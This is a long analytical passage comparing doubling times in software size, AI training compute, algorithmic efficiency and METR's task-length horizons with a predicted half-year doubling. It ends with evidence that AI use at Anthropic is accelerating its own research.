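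A NASA study of flight software (2009) compared the number of non-comment lines of code on ten robotic and three crewed missions from 1968 to 2005. The trend lines rise about tenfold every ten years, or double about every three years. But the doubling time depends heavily on the starting mission. Mariner 6 had 30 lines of code in 1969, Viking had 5,000 in 1975 and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had 545,000 in 2005. The doubling time is 2.5 years from Mariner 6 and 4.4 years from Viking.

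Flight software did not grow at some NASA centres. Its size in Goddard Space Flight Center missions varied between 28,400 and 149,500 lines of code from 1997 to 2009, without a trend. Engineers there were not surprised, because many of the missions did similar things. NASA attributes growth elsewhere mainly to more ambitious missions, so flight software evidently does not grow automatically.

Software in other vehicles has grown at similar rates. AVSI's *Exponential System Complexity*, a web page by an aerospace research consortium, reports that the amount of code in aircraft has doubled about every four years for at least five decades. According to NASA, a typical General Motors car had a million lines of code in 1990 and was projected to have 100 million in 2010, which would be a doubling every three years.

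*The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, by Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), is the largest study of individual programs. They analysed 2,118 open-source projects with 358 million lines of code, after discarding projects that were empty, very short-lived or erratic. The median growth rate, calculated from each project's first and last recorded sizes, was 21 percent a year, which they translate into a doubling every 42 months. Nine large commercial systems did not grow at a significantly different rate, but nine is too few for a reliable comparison.

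Hatton and colleagues give a range of 20 to 22 percent a year and advise managers not to expect much faster growth. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the median, and individual projects varied much more. A quarter of them grew by less than 8 percent a year and another quarter by more than 47 percent, fast enough to double in under 22 months. Half of the projects had less than four and a half years of history, which is rather short for estimating a long-term growth rate.

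In their review of earlier studies, the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system grew fastest, from 170,000 lines of code in 1994 to 2.1 million in 1999, doubling about every 17 months. Another study they reviewed followed the kernel from 1994 to 2008, when it reached 4.9 million lines. The doubling time over that longer period was 30 months, so growth must have slowed considerably after 1999.

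The labour required is one likely reason such growth does not last. Hatton and colleagues point out that a program can keep growing by a constant percentage only if more and more programmers work on it. AVSI estimates that the Airbus A320, with twice as much code as the A310, took 2.14 times the development effort. At that ratio, the effort needed for a program that doubled in size every six months would rise more than fourfold every year. AI tools that write code could ease this limit, but these studies cannot show whether they have, because the data end before such tools came into wide use.

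### The total amount of code

The total amount of open-source code has grown faster than most individual projects. Deshpande and Riehle (2008), in *The Total Growth of Open Source*, added up the code in 5,122 popular projects from 1995 to 2006. The total doubled every 12.5 months, or every 14.9 months excluding very large additions, which often come from copying and pasting.

The number of projects doubled every 13.9 months, almost exactly as fast as the total amount of code. The average project therefore hardly grew, and nearly all of the exponential growth came from new projects. This fits earlier research that Deshpande and Riehle cite, in which most individual projects grew linearly or with the square of their age. Under quadratic growth, a ten-year-old program takes another four years to double in size, and a twenty-year-old program takes more than eight.

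The estimated doubling time is probably too short because the sample consists of projects that were popular in 2007. The early totals therefore omit programs that were important in the 1990s and then faded, which makes growth look steeper.

Two later studies with far larger samples disagree about what happened next. Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, studied 172,833 projects from Open Hub, the successor to the database Deshpande and Riehle used. They found that additions of code, commits (packages of changes that developers submit), new projects and contributors grew exponentially at first, peaked in 2013 and then declined.

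*Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) uses an early 2018 copy of Software Heritage, an archive that tries to collect all public code. The copy held about four billion distinct files and 943 million commits. The number of original files, those whose exact contents had not appeared before, doubled every 22 months, and the number of original commits doubled every 30 months. Growth in both was very regular for two decades, with no peak in 2013.

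The archive is more reliable for those years because it includes a full mirror of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, whereas Open Hub had activity data for only about half of the projects it listed. Dorner and colleagues themselves question whether Open Hub represents open source as a whole, and the decline may reflect a failure to keep its database up to date. The archive's growth rate may be somewhat too high, though, since old code is more likely to have disappeared before it could be archived. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) repeats the figures of 22 and 30 months from the same study, so it adds no evidence about the effect of AI-written code.

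### Whether any single system has doubled every few months

| What doubled | What the series follows | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in popular open-source projects | world total | 1995–2006 | 12.5 to 14.9 months |
| Speed of the fastest computers | successive machines | 1993–2010 | 13 months |
| Code in the Linux kernel | one program | 1994–1999 | 17 months |
| General-purpose computing capacity | world total | 1986–2007 | 18 months |
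| Original public source files | world total | about 1999–2018 | 22 months |
| Transistors on Intel processors | successive models | 1971–2013 | 25 months |
| Instructions per joule on Intel processors | successive models | 1971–2013 | 34 months |
| Flight software at NASA | successive missions | 1968–2005 | 36 months |
| Code in the median software project | single programs | mostly under 8 years | 42 months |
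| Code in aircraft | successive models | about 50 years | 48 months |

Every doubling time in the table is at least a year, but Potapov's prediction requires one of less than six months, or more than fourfold growth every year. Most of the series also track successive products, each designed afresh. Only the Linux kernel and Hatton's projects are single systems that grew over time.

Many programs, especially new and small ones, grow much faster for short periods. The fastest project in Hatton and colleagues' data grew at a rate of 68-fold a year, doubling every two months, but they could not tell whether the most extreme rates came from real development or from developers moving large amounts of existing code into a project.

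Shiltsev describes a burst of this kind in the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago. The collider's luminosity, a measure of performance rather than complexity, determines the rate of particle collisions. After a new period of operation began in 2001, luminosity doubled roughly every six months for about a year, then every 17 months until 2007, and after that only every six years. Engineers made about 30 separate improvements, each worth 14 percent on average, and eventually ran out of good ideas for more.

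None of these studies documents a designed system whose size doubled every few months for several years. This does not refute Potapov, who is predicting a new kind of system, but that system would have to grow at least four times as fast as the number of transistors on a chip and seven times as fast as the median program. These factors are small compared with the speed-ups between genomes, brains and culture. Still, engineers have had strong commercial reasons to achieve them for decades and have not done so.

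### Duplicated and simplified code

Lines of code can exaggerate complexity because many are copies. Rousseau and colleagues cite an analysis of more than four million GitHub projects in which almost 70 percent of the code was exact copies of other files. Software Heritage stores each distinct file only once, which brings its count closer to description length. But it counts a file again if a single character changes, so the 22-month doubling time applies to versions of files. The information in them has probably grown more slowly.

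Programs also get longer without solving harder problems. The software engineer Gerard Holzmann observes that almost every application today has at least as many lines of code as the software of the first lunar lander, though few solve a more difficult problem. Cheap memory lets programmers write less compact code, and ready-made components often include features that the project doesn't need. NASA warns that such unwanted features make testing harder, so the extra code adds some complexity even if it is useless.

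Developers periodically refactor a program, rewriting it to do the same work more cleanly, which can sharply reduce its number of lines of code. Hatton and colleagues treat these reductions as noise, but a forecaster who measured complexity by lines would have to count them as a loss of complexity. Growth in size can also hide simplification. In the study of Linux up to 2008, which covered 800 versions, the average complexity of a function (a small self-contained piece of a program) fell while the kernel as a whole grew 49-fold.

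For its study, NASA defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, and warned that line counts measure this poorly because a short component can be more complex than a long one. Line counts can also fall because complexity has moved elsewhere. NASA's engineers sometimes leave a function out of the flight software because operators on the ground can do the job by hand. This shortens the program but gives the operators more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. A count of the spacecraft's code doesn't include this added work, although the spacecraft and its operators are parts of the same feedback loop.

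## Growth in the computing power and efficiency of AI training

Transistor counts and lines of code have doubled more slowly than once a year, but the computing power that companies use to train the largest AI models has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), it has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which is slightly less than Potapov's half year. But training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it doesn't measure how complex the resulting model is.

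### Estimating training compute

Most modern AI models are neural networks. Their parameters are numbers that set how strongly the units of the network affect one another, and training adjusts these numbers. For each training example, the computer calculates the network's output and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The second step takes about twice as many operations as the first. In a language model, calculating the output takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so training takes about 2 × 3 = 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word):

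C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Another method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the share of that speed they reach in practice. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post also known as "AI and Compute", applies both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. With a utilization of one third, this gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. Counting the operations directly (1.2 million images, 90 passes through them and 4.5 billion operations per image) gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷.

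Companies now often keep secret the figures needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model from its test scores. Such an estimate cannot be used to test whether more compute improves the scores, but it can still help establish a growth trend. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the first or last value would change the doubling time by only about 8 percent.

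The estimates normally cover only the final training run. They leave out failed runs and experiments, which probably used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How 3.4 months became six

In its 2018 post, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its fit used about 15 systems, chosen because they were well known and used a lot of compute for their time. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet and appeared 61 months later. Applied to just these two systems, the two-point formula also gives 3.4 months.

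*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute for 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, multiplying each value by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors. They left out systems that used unusually little compute for their time, but kept unusually large ones because they wanted to study the leading models.

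Their data also show why OpenAI's estimate was shorter.

| Models included | Period | Number of models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| All except unusually large ones | September 2012 to December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| Unusually large ones only | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months |
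| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues find nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI for almost the same period, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. Leaving out the largest models lengthens the doubling time somewhat, and adding the next four years lengthens it more. The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part because the line for the first part ends at about 10²¹ operations and the line for the second begins at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The first part ended with a few very large game-playing systems, while the second includes many ordinary research models.

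Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the unusually large models as a separate trend that began in late 2015, when companies became willing to spend far more on a single model. They picked these models by eye, chose a numerical threshold afterwards, and are not confident in the distinction. But a single trend in which compute doubled every 3.4 months clearly failed after 2017. According to an analysis they cite, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's trend would have required an increase of several hundredfold.

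Forecasts were already using the fast estimate by then. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Alexey Turchin gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and thinks that growth in AI hardware could provide enough computing power for near-human abilities within a decade. He suggests that the growth could last at least five more years, which would have meant a 145,000-fold increase. (He is not Valentin Turchin, who developed the theory of metasystem transitions.)

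The largest training run estimated by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about 3,300 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used nearly eight years earlier, so the record for training compute doubled every 7.9 months over that period. From AlexNet to Grok 4, it doubled every 5.2 months. Much of the disagreement about the growth rate comes from whether a series begins or ends with AlphaGo Zero.

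### Growth rates in 2026

Epoch AI's current estimate follows the language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they appeared.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
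| Capacity of all AI chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 21 months |

Training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year (90 percent interval), doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Recent growth is less certain. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in spring 2026, but if the trend had continued, the largest would have been about three times bigger by then. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used, or growth may have paused.

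Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million in January 2026. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million. In August 2024 the largest known data centre had 80,000, by Epoch AI's count.

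An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. At one-third utilization, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 12 days. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, a run in November 2026 would need about 8.5 times as much compute as Grok 4's and would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 100 days. Staying on the trend is therefore still feasible, but it would require the largest site in the world.

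The choice of measure affects even these hardware figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because the second measure also includes memory and the links between chips. The doubling times are 8.7 and 5.5 months, so the growth of the same chips is slower than Potapov's limit by the first measure and faster by the second.

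### Getting the same performance with less compute

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this effect from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The models had all taken a test of how well they predict the next token in a standard collection of text. Their prediction error, or loss, L, roughly follows the formula

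L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a steady percentage increase in N and D, so a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. They estimated the percentage from the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

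Extrapolated over nine years, the fitted rate would make training about 22,000 times more efficient, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a serious flaw in the method. It treats all models published on the same date as equally efficient, although some laboratories have better techniques than others. If laboratories with better techniques also use more compute, or less, the fit confuses the effects of technique and compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which would make the halving time about six years.

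Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations and measured the compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with a generous allowance for methods they did not test, the total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

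Most of the missing gain may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. They extrapolated to 2023 along the compute trend for notable models, which is less steep than the trend for the top models alone, and estimated a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations together. The change to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, from about 10¹⁸ operations in the largest experiments to about 10²³.

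If gains from an algorithm depend on scale, efficiency can appear to grow even when nobody invents anything. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the advantage would double every 17 months, although the transformer had not changed. A researcher who compared each year's transformer with an earlier transformer would find no progress.

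Other recent estimates of the halving time are much shorter than eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability, and its main estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks for later models that match the capability of earlier ones with less compute. Its weighted average corresponds to a halving time of two months.

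Direct comparisons like MIRI's can produce very inaccurate estimates of efficiency growth when they cover few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year. Some of the savings also come from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute, but that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original. Methods that let a developer match existing models with less compute therefore do not necessarily help anyone build a more capable model than any that exists.

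Ho's own best guess is now that training efficiency grows tenfold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from better data and from the further training models receive after they learn to predict text. He finds the rate hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the second should be about a million times as efficient. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain.

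*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times between six and eight months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One is Ho and colleagues' estimate, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

### Capability per parameter

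*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes another measure of efficiency, capability density. It compares a model with a reference series of models of different sizes:

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same performance) / (actual parameters)

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University, reports that the maximum density of open models doubled about every 3.3 months. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The researchers estimated the densities of 29 open models from standard tests and fitted an exponential to the highest values.

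This is a trend in records, like Sharov's genome series. The measure is also relative, and the Tsinghua researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately. They expect the law to hold for a long time because they believe language models have great potential, but that gives little reason to expect any particular doubling time.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) offers a stronger criticism. It tested how many facts 100 open models had retained and found that accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If density doubled every 3.5 months, as a later estimate of the same law suggests, models of a fixed size should also have gained about 15 points a year, but their gain between September 2023 and June 2026 was indistinguishable from zero. Density did rise on tests of reasoning, so the law seems to describe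 some abilities and not others.

Higher density also does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for training. By C ≈ 6ND, a model with half as many parameters that trains on twice as much text needs the same compute. The smaller model needs less compute to run, which is why density matters most for models on phones and other small devices.

### Combining growth in compute and efficiency

Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain and call the product effective compute. If compute doubles every T₁ months and efficiency every T₂ months, their product grows as

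2^(t/T₁) · 2^(t/T₂) = 2^(t(1/T₁ + 1/T₂))

The doubling time T of the product therefore satisfies

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

Doubling times of six and eight months combine to a doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI's 2018 figure was also 3.4 months, but the match is a coincidence because that figure covered compute alone. The next table uses the current compute doubling time of 5.2 months.

| Basis of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency doubles every | Effective compute doubles every |
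|---|---|---|
| Small experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ operations | 10.4 months | 3.5 months |
| Fit to language models from 2012 to 2023 | 8.4 months | 3.2 months |
| Ho's interval, low end (2-fold a year) | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Ho's best guess (10-fold a year) | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| Ho's interval, high end (50-fold a year) | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |

Every combined figure is well below half a year, but that follows from the first input, which alone is below half a year.

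The rule is correct for past growth, but it can mislead in a forecast because it treats compute and efficiency as independent. If many efficiency gains appear only at larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that efficiency growth depends entirely on compute growth. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

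### Money, chips and electricity

Spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying a 3.5-fold yearly rise in cost by a 1.49-fold rise in performance per dollar gives a 5.2-fold yearly rise in compute, close to the measured growth. If spending on the largest runs stopped rising, training compute would double only every 21 months, as it did before 2010.

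Spending is still rising quickly. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If OpenAI's computing budget continued to triple every year, it would pass that amount in 2029.

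The companies that build the data centres are also running short of operating cash to pay for them. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need loans, new investors or savings to keep expanding at the same rate, so growth depends increasingly on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to be profitable.

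Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, the total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled in one quarter of 2026, though one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

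Leading AI companies can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI would use all of it after about five years. The five leading developers together used about 40 percent, so if they all grew fourfold a year, they would use all of the world's capacity in about two years, around the beginning of 2028.

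Training compute has also grown partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power applied to leading runs grew only about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would double about every nine and a half months if runs stopped getting longer. Companies have a reason to limit run length, because a model that trains for two years uses methods that are two years old when it is finished.

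Electricity and construction limit growth, especially over the next few years. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If their power use kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States today. More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing, but OpenAI's power use tripled each year even as its chips improved.

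A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of early 2028 are already planned or under construction. The largest in Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with a projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, but training compute would have to grow 6.5-fold between November 2026 and January 2028 to stay on trend. A training run that kept to the trend would therefore take about 260 days at Hyperion, compared with 100 days for the run of November 2026. Companies could shorten it by connecting several sites or by using less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

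Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. This looks rather optimistic for training compute, because chip supply and the largest planned sites are both growing more slowly. The doubling time seems more likely to lengthen to about nine months by 2028, unless companies find a way to devote a much larger share of their chips to single training runs.

### Training compute and a model's complexity

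A developer can double training compute without adding parameters by training the same model on twice as much text. Compute is therefore a poor measure of the number of components. If developers increase parameters and text in equal proportion, as researchers now recommend to get the best performance from a given amount of compute, each grows as the square root of compute. Parameters then double every 10.4 months, while compute doubles every 5.2 months.

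In practice, parameter counts have often grown even more slowly. According to earlier work cited by Sevilla and colleagues, they doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2021, although those of language models grew faster for a time after 2016. Measured by component count, AI models have mostly not met Potapov's half-year limit, even while their training compute roughly did.

Measuring complexity by description length leads to a similar conclusion, because more training changes the values of the parameters but not the number of bits they take up. This is consistent with the lack of progress in facts stored per parameter, since better methods apparently cannot reduce the space each fact needs.

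Logical depth is the complexity measure closest to training compute, because both count computing steps. But an object produced by a long computation is deep only if no much shorter computation would produce it, and efficiency gains in training suggest that shorter ones often exist. Each such gain raises effective compute, whereas a shorter way to compute the same model would lower that model's logical depth.

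More parameters and compute do not guarantee a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large and widely seen as a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

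## Growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do rather than inputs such as parameters and training compute. It estimates the length of tasks these systems can complete, and that length has recently been doubling in less than half a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

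METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, January 2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors, warns that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

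To find the horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. If several people complete a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. If nobody does, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

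p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis the curve is S-shaped. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. For each model, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

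The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope of the fitted line.

### From seven months to less than four

The original plot, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published version 1.1 of its estimates, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and compared the trends (METR, 2026).

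| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter when the series starts later. The often-quoted figure of about four months is the 131-day doubling time for the series starting in 2023. The first row is a weak test of the new tasks because METR did not rerun models from before 2023 and reused their old estimates.

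According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models could by then do nearly everything in the enlarged set, so METR needed longer tasks. METR released its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This is consistent with METR's January note, which reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every 3.5 months.

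The update also included tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easy to arrange when a computer can check them, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder when nobody can tell for months whether a research direction was a good choice. The 3.6-month figure may therefore describe only the kind of work that is easiest to check.

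### How certain the horizons and the doubling time are

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the tasks gave little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

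METR's own tests show how much the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon. When its analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few of them.

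The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and allowed for error in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope.

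An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates. The reanalysis also kept METR's tasks, and the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the human times. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although none of the models had changed.

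Another problem is that doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI depends on the time a task takes humans, without assuming the relationship is a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

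Models crossed the easy stretch too early for this to have produced a false acceleration. According to the horizons Lee lists, models went from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly within the easy stretch, and doubled every 6.3 months. From then until February 2026, when they reached 12 hours, they doubled every 3.4 months, even though each doubling was harder. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the lowest plausible value, the later doubling time is still only 4.8 months. Measured by difficulty, progress has probably accelerated more than the horizons indicate.

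It is less clear whether the acceleration is continuing. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, finds that a steady exponential and curves with a rising growth rate fit the data about equally well.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Potapov's argument depends on technologies that speed up their own development. This feedback must be stronger than in Kurzweil's basic equations, where the doubling time stays constant.

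METR looked for such feedback inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute and internal test scores, including those of unreleased models. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that the pace has about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

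METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR does not think they explain why it has lasted.

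The Anthropic study is better evidence for Potapov's claim than a list of historical milestones, because it measures one company's progress on one scale and examines the cause. In the feedback loop Rodriguez describes, each better model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. But METR has measured only one speed-up. If the pace doubled once and then stayed the same, growth would still be exponential, with a shorter doubling time, whereas Potapov's claim requires the pace to keep rising.

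METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times as more information came in. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

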